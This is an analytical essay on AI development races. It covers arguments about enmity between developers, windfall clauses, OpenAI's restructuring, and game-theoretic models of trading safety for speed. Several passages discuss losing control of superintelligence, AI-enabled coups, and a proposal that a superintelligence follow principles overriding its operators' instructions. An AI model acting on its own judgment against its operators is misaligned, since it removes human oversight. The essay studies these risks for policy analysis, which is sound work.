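Anthropic says it builds frontier AI because, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier. The earlier example of careful developer A and careless developer B supports this reasoning, as long as A does not cut its safety work to go faster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that care would not make a difference. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI engineers with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor. The operators neglected their safety manuals, but the manuals existed and physicists understood the reactor. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI engineers have neither safety manuals nor a comparable understanding of their machines. They write that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest",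 so the builder's good intentions do not matter. If they are right, no developer can succeed safely, and there is no difference between safe winners for enmity to measure.

Their conclusion depends on today's engineers having almost no chance of success, and experts disagree about how hard control would be. But much of the argument holds even if the chance isn't zero. If a careful developer had a 10 per cent chance of a good result and a careless one had 2 per cent, replacing the careless winner with the careful one would raise the chance by 8 percentage points. Waiting until the methods were good enough for an 80 per cent chance would raise it by another 70. The winner's care matters most when the problem is hard enough that careless developers would fail but easy enough that careful ones would succeed.

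In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that if someone worked out how to align AI (make it pursue the aims people intend), he would want that person to win. He thought nobody had done so yet. Even then, he would prefer everyone to adopt the solution, with a victory for its inventors as second best. A developer that argues it should win therefore needs evidence that its methods work and that its rivals would refuse to use them. Its belief that it is the careful one is weak evidence, because every developer can believe that.

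### Democracies and authoritarian states

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American victory. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake.

Aschenbrenner starts from the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology over the world's fourth-largest army. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be equally decisive. He thinks the leader could find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

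A dictator with that power might never fall. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a coup. Robots that obeyed one leader would remove that threat to his rule, and AI could check every citizen for signs of dissent. Aschenbrenner trusts democracies because they can try things and correct their mistakes. He doesn't know what the right values are, and he says his worry is not simply that "our values are better".

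He also argues that a lead would improve safety. A country two years ahead could pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check its AI, while a country two months ahead would have no time to spare.

Company leaders and American officials have made shorter versions of this argument. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The White House made global dominance its aim in 2025. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". President Trump's version was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to a September 2026 news report cited by Rendall and colleagues.

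Some of these people stand to profit from a race. Lawfare pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. That is a reason to check his reasoning rather than rely on his authority, though it doesn't make him wrong.

Several steps in the plan are doubtful. Rendall and colleagues note that it requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either frighten Beijing into accepting American safety rules or disarm it without unacceptable harm. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. If it isn't, American restraint is less likely to let China get there first. The safety argument depends on a lead of years, but Bostrom estimates that today's developers are a few months apart.

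The fear of permanent dictatorship is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on the Gulf War comparison or on Aschenbrenner's plan for using a lead. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, call it reasonable. This fear is the best reason to assign a rival state a high enmity.

### Whether a victory would be final

A rival can shut others out permanently only if the race has a lasting winner, and most technologies have not produced one. Alexander points out that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants do not control the world. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota and Tesla later became just as important. Every developed country now has electricity, cars and computers.

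A country that is behind in stealth technology has slightly worse planes, but a country that is behind in developing nuclear weapons has no bomb at all. Alexander thinks AI is like stealth technology except in a sudden takeoff, where AI improves itself past some threshold almost overnight. He objects to people who treat AI as an ordinary technology when discussing safety but describe competition with China as a race for survival.

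He was sceptical of a sudden takeoff because computing power so often limits progress. The estimates that Chan and colleagues cite make rapid self-improvement harder to rule out now, though even those estimates have it happening over months rather than overnight. Katzke and Futerman point out that control is hardest when abilities grow fast enough to give a decisive military advantage, because methods that worked on one system may fail on a far more capable one and nobody would have time to invent new ones. To be consistent, a government that expects an overnight leap in military power should also expect a higher than ordinary level of risk.

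Alexander goes further and doubts that the winner's identity would matter much even after a singularity that went well. He argues that Xi Jinping, China's leader, put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not have that fear. Such a ruler would also have more wealth than anyone could use, and so would lose almost nothing by sharing it. Alexander would accept decisions made by China's National People's Congress, under the US constitution, or under Meta's corporate charter, and he does not think the difference is worth any large risk to survival. This amounts to setting enmity near zero for all the likely winners.

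Alexander makes an exception for sadists and admits that the exception is "doing a lot of work". His argument is also more convincing about wealth than about belief. A ruler who considers a religion or an opinion wicked may suppress it even when it threatens nobody, and Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese Communist Party to enforce its own idea of truth. If Alexander is wrong about a winner's decency, nobody could correct the mistake.

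### Power at home

A democratic country could win the race and stop being democratic. If superintelligence lets one state overpower all the others, whoever controls it can also overpower everyone else in that state. Katzke and Futerman say that the controller could be one company, one project leader or part of the security establishment, and that a coup would become far more likely to succeed. The obedient robots that Aschenbrenner describes would be just as useful to an elected leader who refused to leave office.

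Aschenbrenner hopes the American system of divided power would hold. That system depends on people who can refuse an unlawful order, and obedient machines would replace many of them. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal commands. They doubt that a project working quickly and in secret would get these principles right, or that anyone could make superintelligence compatible with democracy.

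This lowers enmity, because enmity compares the rival's victory with the developer's own. Suppose a developer values a victory by a well-behaved democracy at 100, a safe victory by an authoritarian rival at 40 and a disaster at 0. Enmity is then 60 ÷ 100, or 0.6. If the developer thinks its own side's victory has an even chance of ending in a dictatorship as bad as the rival's, that victory is worth only 70, and enmity falls to 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. In the United States and China example, that drop alone would change the decision from building to holding back.

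A company's victory could have a similar result without a coup. *FHI Report*, a summary of the windfall clause for effective altruists, describes an AI that doesn't cause extinction but mainly serves the shareholders of the company that built it, perhaps permanently. OpenAI's Sam Altman accepts at least part of this concern. When the company filed to go public in June 2026, he argued that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a few companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

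### Promises to share the winnings

Developers would have less to fear from a rival's victory if every possible winner had promised to share the benefits. Bostrom proposed such a promise, the common good principle, in *Superintelligence*. It holds that people should develop superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He hoped researchers and organisations would adopt it voluntarily and that laws and treaties might follow.

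The principle covers power as well as money, but it gives the losers no way to enforce it, and an honest winner could still have an unusual idea of what benefits humanity. Bostrom suggested that a company could make part of the principle concrete with a windfall clause. The company would distribute its profits as usual up to a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above that with everyone.

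*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) outlines a contract based on the idea, and a longer report with the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) develops it. Under the illustrative rates, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of everything above that.

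Their worked example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Part of the year's profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Remaining $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total: $5,000 billion | 9.8% on average | $488.12 billion |

Nearly half a trillion dollars a year would help many people who had lost their jobs to AI, but it would do less to discourage racing, because the winner would still keep 90 per cent of its profits. In the earlier example, where the winner permanently gets 20 a year and the others get 10, a clause that took a tenth of the winner's share would lower the break-even loss only from about 13 points to 11 (leaving out the interim gain). Even a company whose profits equalled half of world output would pay 44 per cent of them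 and keep the rest, which would be 28 per cent of world output.

The promise is cheap to make early. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of earning such profits from 2060 onwards. With a discount rate of about 10 per cent, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. A direct calculation from the same assumptions gives about $1.1 billion, which is still small for a promise on this scale. They argue that the low expected cost also makes the clause legal for an American company, since courts judge such decisions by what the directors knew at the time. In 2005, when Facebook was small, its directors gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that later earned him more than $5 billion.

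A company might sign the clause to attract staff, win public goodwill or reduce the risk that a government will seize its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but companies, not voters, have to agree to a clause, and it can send money abroad, which most taxes do not. Critics worry that the clause would discourage investment. If a company owed 25 per cent of its pre-tax profit in tax and another 50 per cent under the clause, a project that returned 20 per cent would leave its owners 5 per cent.

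The clause's biggest weakness is enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting could close most accounting loopholes, but concede that the clause alone probably cannot force a company to pay if it refuses. A company with superintelligence might also be more powerful than the courts. The clause therefore works best if the winner is rich but still subject to law, and would help least in the takeover that Aschenbrenner fears.

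### What companies have promised so far

No leading AI developer has announced signing a windfall clause. OpenAI used to have a comparable arrangement, which capped its investors' returns and gave its nonprofit most of the rights to future profits. It gave this up when it restructured in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that all shareholders now own ordinary stock and share any gains in proportion to their holdings. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company and will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

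The OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake is a claim on a larger share of profits than the illustrative windfall clause would take from a company until its profits passed about 13 per cent of world output. But a stake does not oblige anyone to pay. The company can reinvest its profits, new share issues can shrink the foundation's percentage, and the foundation decides when to spend. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, announced a first commitment of $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks, without giving a deadline. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025. The new structure existed for only the last two months of that year, so later figures will be a fairer test of its giving.

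The foundation also appoints the company's directors and, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, can veto the release of new models. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so the foundation is a weak check on the company. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) thinks OpenAI's recent changes put profit ahead of safety.

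OpenAI has explored giving the US government 5 per cent of the company, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026). The stake would spread its gains among Americans but do little for anyone else, and it would give the government a financial interest in a company it may need to restrain.

Another of OpenAI's agreements shows how easily companies can drop an advance promise. Its contract with Microsoft had terms that depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed. In April they announced payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison (2026) interprets as the end of the AGI clause. Two companies can rewrite a contract between themselves whenever both want to. O'Keefe and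 colleagues propose making the body that distributes the money a party to the windfall clause, so that a company could not cancel it alone. They also want small payments to start well before profits become enormous, which would show early whether the company intends to comply.

### Evidence that should change an estimate of enmity

Nobody can measure enmity precisely, but a developer can calculate how high it must be to justify racing, such as 0.44 in the example of the United States and China. The developer can then judge whether the evidence puts enmity with its rival clearly above or below that level.

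The estimate should go up if:

- The rival could go through several generations of AI before anyone caught up. A three-month lead means much less if each generation takes six months to train.
- The rival is replacing soldiers, police or officials with machines that obey one person.
- The rival already persecutes people who pose no threat to it. Alexander's optimism assumes that rulers persecute out of fear.
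- The rival weakens its promises to share as they become more valuable.

It should go down if:

- Outsiders hold claims on the rival's gains that they could enforce, and the rival has already paid some of them.
- Courts, legislators or independent directors have recently stopped the rival's leaders from doing something they wanted.
- Several developers remain close together, so that a win would not last.
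- The developer's own government or board is losing the checks that made its victory look better.

A rival's poor safety record belongs in the estimate of how likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Counting it again as enmity would make racing look better than it is. Speeches about freedom or benefiting humanity should hardly change the estimate of enmity, since a leader who meant to keep everything would make them too.

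Enmity should usually be lower between companies than between states. Two American companies answer to the same courts and sell to the same customers, and many investors could own shares in both. If one succeeded safely, the other's owners would lose money and standing but keep most of the benefits of a good outcome, unless the winner was likely to escape the law entirely. A company that treats a domestic competitor's victory as a catastrophe needs evidence about that competitor. Aschenbrenner's argument is about dictatorships, so it doesn't provide that evidence.

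## Estimating how much racing lowers the odds of a good outcome

In the comparison between private gain and shared benefit, *d* is the number of percentage points by which racing lowers the chance of a good outcome. We can't estimate it from past cases, because transformative AI has never been developed before. Researchers have instead modeled races in which developers can give up safety for speed, and calculated how much safety they would give up. One input is enmity, because a developer that dreads a rival's victory will take more risks to prevent it.

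### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the model that most later ones build on. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

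Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. µ measures how much skill counts compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so at µ = 2 the gap between the most and least skilled possible teams is twice what a team can gain that way. When µ is near 0, skill hardly counts, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

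In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since all the teams are in the same position, they choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. We can find that *s* by considering a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

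- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Its own win is worth *s* and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε × *se*/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting precautions as long as the gain is larger than the loss. They stop when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

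*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

At µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the risk is 80 per cent. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but the gain from cutting a precaution stays the same.

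With two teams and enmity of 0.5, the formula gives complete safety, so the risk falls to zero. A developer therefore has to consider its rival's enmity as well as its own, because the rival's enmity affects how careful the rival will be. The zero should not be taken literally, because it assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough.

### What teams know about each other

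If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', then in equilibrium a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the fewest precautions. A weak team will probably lose, so its precautions will rarely matter, and cutting them gives it some chance of winning. A strong team expects to win and to live with the AI it has built, so it has more reason to take precautions.

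With two teams, µ = 2 and *e* = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability, and the more capable team still wins. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2, so the winner's capability averages 4/3. The winner's safety level therefore averages 2/3, and the risk of disaster is 33 per cent. With the same numbers but no information, both teams would have chosen complete safety.

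If everyone knows every team's capability, the risk depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without the second team trying to overtake. With enmity *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can therefore set its safety no higher than 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible margins at µ = 2, the risk is 42 per cent.

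The formulas give these risks of disaster for other cases.

| µ | Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

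Information makes the race more dangerous because some teams learn that they have little to lose by cutting corners. A team that doesn't know any team's capabilities, including its own, has to allow for the possibility that it is the strongest and would win anyway. Weak teams become reckless once they know their own capabilities, and any two teams close together at the front become reckless once they know everyone's.

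The third row shows that more information isn't always worse. When enmity and µ are both low, it is safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of half a point is enough for the leader to take every precaution, and with full information the leader knows when it has that lead.

These results do not make a good case for developers to hide their progress. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. The no-information column also poorly describes today's industry, where companies release models every few months and competitors can test them.

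### When the leader can lose by bad luck

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, but research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states and use a number, *m*, for how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.1 points ahead wins 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when *m* is 6, and almost always when *m* is 50.

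Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut their precautions drastically if they learn they are close. The second effect is larger only when the race is highly decisive. In their main illustration, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6 and more dangerous above 6. Having no information is never more dangerous than private knowledge.

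Three historical cases illustrate these effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up. The American government believed it was far behind and built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Also in 1957, the launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals.

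These cases show that beliefs about a rival can change a country's pace. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a country can build more missiles without building each one less carefully. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose the cases to illustrate the model and did not test it on a full list of technology races.

Decisiveness is hard to measure, but one possible indicator is how confident people are about the path ahead. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and they put far more money into speed. AI development looks fairly decisive by this test. According to Rendall and colleagues, developers have been able to turn more data and computing power into steadily better performance for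 at least a decade.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster, for example because both sides run dangerous tests. This makes each side less careful, since its precautions now also benefit a rival that wins. In the first example, with two teams, µ = 1, enmity of 1 and no information, the risk would rise from 50 to 75 per cent if the loser's precautions mattered as much as the winner's. This may apply to AI developers, because a company that is behind can still lose control of a dangerous system.

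### How many competitors there are

In Armstrong's model, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, but never when teams know no capabilities or all of them. In the last two rows of the table, going from two teams to five reduces the risk slightly in the private column but more than doubles it in the public one.

With private information, a disaster is possible only if even the strongest team is weak enough to cut corners. At µ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, a team cuts corners if its capability is below 1.5 when there are two teams, or below 3 when there are five. All the teams fall below the threshold 14 per cent of the time with two teams and 24 per cent of the time with five. But when all five are below it, the strongest is usually only just below and so cuts corners only slightly. The risk in these cases averages one in three with two teams and one in six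 with five, so the overall risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

The benefit of extra teams grows as µ rises. At µ = 6, the risk is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. But at this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only once the risk has fallen to about 5 per cent, or about 2.5 per cent with an enmity of 1. Extra competitors therefore help only in races that are already fairly safe, and a merger usually makes a dangerous race safer.

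*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about mergers from different assumptions. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

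The number of competitors is itself partly a result of the race. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, ask which teams would enter a contest in which everyone pays and only the winner gets a prize. If two teams spend *x*₁ and *x*₂ and the prize is worth 1, the first team wins with probability

*a* × *x*₁ ÷ (*b* + *x*₁ + *x*₂)

Here *a* is the best chance the team could have with its technology, *b* measures how hard the research is for it, and *c* is the cost of each unit of effort. The team's competition coefficient is *a*/*c* − *b*, which is the most effort all the teams together can spend before that team expects to lose money.

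If two teams both have *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, and the stronger has *a* = 0.6 while the weaker has *a* = 0.5, their coefficients are 5 and 4. Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team tries to maximise its chance of winning without expecting a loss. The stronger team therefore spends 5, and the weaker team stays out because it would lose money by spending anything. With any number of teams, only the team or teams with the highest coefficient enter. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that there would never be many serious competitors, and in 2018 they counted about half a dozen.

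If the stronger team wants profit more than victory, it spends less. With these numbers, it would spend about 0.8 and the weaker team about 3.2, so the weaker team would be more likely to win. Adding a second prize for less ambitious AI makes teams invest more, which raises the quality of their research but also makes it more likely that one of them will build AGI.

Teams in this model do not choose how safe to be, so it yields no estimate of *d*. It is useful mainly for showing that a policy can change who takes part. For instance, a tax on unsafe AGI would lower every team's coefficient, and in the example the stronger team would give up at a tax rate of 83 per cent. The model also predicts that a slightly weaker team stays out altogether, which is hard to reconcile with an industry in which several companies of different strengths are spending heavily.

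### Racing when even the winner expects to lose

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that reaches AGI can expect to benefit only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the risk of disaster is so high that reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there first, yet the firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they do so because a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

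In an invented example, five equal firms are racing, and the chance that AGI ends in disaster is 30 per cent. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −3.

- The firm that wins can expect 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.
- A firm that races and has a one-in-five chance of winning can expect 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.76.
- A firm that drops out while the others continue can expect −0.3 × 3 = −0.9.

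Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0, but each does better to race than to drop out alone if its exit leaves the risk unchanged. If one firm's exit cut the risk from 30 to 25 per cent, dropping out would be worth −0.75, slightly better than racing. As with Miller's investors, the better choice depends on how much the firm's own participation adds to the danger.

In this model, giving each firm more computing power and money always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer because firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Above the critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms and improve it in one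 with many. Nobody has shown whether the present industry is above or below the critical number.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, has a more pessimistic result about races already under way. In Tan's model, a developer chooses when to deploy an AGI, knowing that a rival may do so first. A disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so the harm lowers the payoffs for going first and going second by the same amount and cancels out when the developer compares them. Tan concludes that even an enormous disaster would not deter either side, and calls the conditions in which both deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". This region grows as the disaster gets worse, because more deployments carry an expected loss while the developers' behaviour stays the same.

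*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, two states choose between racing and pausing, and both pause if a disaster is bad enough. The results differ because a state that pauses makes its own AI safe. Its choice therefore affects the probability of disaster, and the cost of a disaster does not cancel when the state compares racing with pausing. In Tan's model, that cost cancels because a developer that waits is exposed to the same danger from its rival.

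Tan's assumption is reasonable for a developer whose rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system regardless of what the developer does. It is much less reasonable if the rival is more careful, months behind, or hurrying mainly because the developer is. In those cases waiting lowers the risk, so the size of the disaster matters again. Tan also finds that sharing enough of the prize with the loser would remove the suicide region, which supports the idea behind a windfall clause.

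### What the models leave out

Developers in most of these models choose their level of safety only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make this point about Armstrong's and Bueno de Mesquita's models, and analyse a race in which two firms can keep responding to each other. Real developers can see a rival's new AI model and change their plans within weeks, which could make them more reckless or more restrained.

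States can also wait to deploy a risky technology until they have learned how to reduce its dangers, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about whether they do. If the states are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader. In Armstrong's model, teams have no reason to wait, because a team can have complete safety at any time by accepting a lower score.

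Armstrong's model also assumes, for simplicity, that each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit, and this may matter more than the previous omission. Some safety work also makes AI more useful, for example by making it follow instructions more reliably. If each unit of safety reduced speed by *k* units, the same derivation would give *s* = µ ÷ (*k* × *e* × *n*). With *k* at one half, two teams with µ = 1 and enmity of 1 would choose complete safety, and the risk would fall from 50 per cent to zero. With *k* at 2, their safety level would be only 0.25.

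The models also leave out some ways racing could cause harm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that fast development gives society less time to adapt, which could be dangerous even if no developer skipped any tests. Rendall and colleagues add the risk of war. States can count missiles and planes but cannot easily count or compare AI, so two rivals might both believe they would win a conflict. Each might also strike early in a crisis for fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. If racing makes these dangers more likely, *d* should include them in addition to any risk the models estimate.

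### Whether anyone has measured the inputs

For any real AI race, nobody has measured µ, enmity, decisiveness or how much safety slows developers down. The number of competitors is the easiest to measure, though even that depends on whether a company a year behind is still in the race. Tan cites the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 and said the company was putting product releases ahead of safety. Their departure is evidence that developers sometimes trade safety for speed, but it does not show how much safety they give up.

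Experiments can measure how people behave in an artificial race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares human players with AI language models in a game where companies choose between safe and unsafe development over an average of nine rounds. Unsafe development always gives a higher payoff within a round, but it adds to the risk that the winner will suffer a setback at the end. The language models tended towards extreme strategies, while the people varied more. That variety is a reason to doubt models of racing that assume all developers make the same choice. The experiment cannot help to estimate the real danger, because the experimenters chose the risk and applied it only to the winner.

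*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* has the closest thing to a measured value of *d*. In its model, an AI built by a state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one built by a state that pauses has none. The 15 per cent comes from surveys of experts. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. In an earlier survey, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. Typical estimates for human extinction alone are around 5 per cent.

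These surveys asked about the danger from AI in general, without asking how much of it comes from racing. If careful development would still have a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing adds only 5 points. If researchers already expected developers to be fairly careful when they answered, an all-out race could add more than 15. The figure is best treated as a convenient starting point.

### Turning a risk figure into *d*

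The quantity *d* is how much a developer lowers the odds of a good outcome by racing instead of holding back. It depends on what the developer's rival does, and it is not the same as the risk of disaster in a race.

In the first example, two teams with µ = 1 and enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50 per cent. If both switched to complete safety, each would still win half the time, but the risk would fall to zero. Racing therefore lowers the pair's chance of a good outcome by 50 percentage points.

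One team acting alone can reduce the risk much less. If it chooses complete safety while its rival stays at 0.5, it wins only when its capability is more than 0.5 higher, which happens 12.5 per cent of the time. Otherwise the rival wins, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster, so the overall risk is 0.875 × 50, or about 44 per cent. For this team, *d* is therefore about 6 points, and racing raises its chance of winning by 37.5 points.

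The team could reduce the overall risk a little more by being slightly less careful. The risk would be lowest, at just under 43 per cent, if the team's safety level were 0.83, where it would win 22 per cent of the time. More caution than that would raise the risk, because its careless rival would win more often. In a race of five teams, each with a safety level of 0.2, a single team that switched to complete safety would win only about once in 16,000 races, so the risk would stay at 80 per cent.

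The same calculation works for *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*. If two states are equally capable and fairly sure how to build superintelligence (the model's uncertainty is set at 0.1), one that races against a paused rival wins 82 per cent of the time. Racing therefore adds 12.3 points of risk if the rival has paused, but only 2.7 points if the rival is already racing, because the rival would probably have won and brought most of the danger anyway.

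The last two columns of this table use the invented payoffs from the original example of the break-even loss.

| Case | Rise in chance of winning (*w*) | Fall in chance of a good outcome (*d*) | Break-even loss, no discounting | Break-even loss, discounting at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's model, rival at half safety | 37.5 points | 6.3 points | 1.9 points | 61 points |
| 15% risk, rival also races | 31.8 points | 2.7 points | 1.6 points | 51 points |
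| 15% risk, rival pauses | 31.8 points | 12.3 points | 1.6 points | 51 points |

A developer should hold back if *d* exceeds the break-even loss. It should hold back in all three cases without discounting, but race in all three at a discount rate of 3 per cent. Discounting multiplies the break-even loss by more than thirty, while the estimates of *d* differ by less than a factor of five. With these payoffs, deciding how much the distant future counts would be more useful than a better estimate of *d*.

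The estimate of *d* matters more if the winner keeps an advantage. If the winner permanently got 20 a year and the loser 10, and the rival had paused, the break-even loss without discounting would be about 17 points. A *d* of 12.3 would favour racing. But if racing carried a risk of 25 per cent instead of 15 and still raised the chance of winning by the same amount, *d* would be about 20 and the developer should hold back.

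A developer can improve on these general figures with what it knows about its own work. It can list the tests it would skip to go faster, how long each takes and what each has found in the past. If a six-week test has found a serious flaw in one of the last five models, skipping it saves six weeks and adds roughly a 20 per cent chance of releasing a model with such a flaw. The developer still has to judge how often such a flaw would lead to a disaster, and it cannot use a test's record to estimate dangers that the test cannot detect.

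## Predicting what a rival will do

Racing adds much more risk if the rival has paused than if it is already racing, so a developer needs some idea of what its rival will do. The developer usually can't see the rival's plans, but it can work out what the rival would gain or lose from each choice.

### One table, three games

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, offers a simple way to predict what a rival will do. Two developers each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If only one races, it builds the AI. If both race, each has an even chance of building it first. The builder loses control of its AI with probability *q*, which is a disaster for both. Otherwise, the builder gains something and the other developer loses the same amount.

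Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a disaster −90, and *q*, the chance of disaster, is 5 per cent. If one developer races while its rival pauses, the racer can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, or 5, and the rival can expect −0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, or −14. If both race, each is as likely to win as to lose, so those payoffs cancel out and the risk of disaster leaves each with an expected −4.5.

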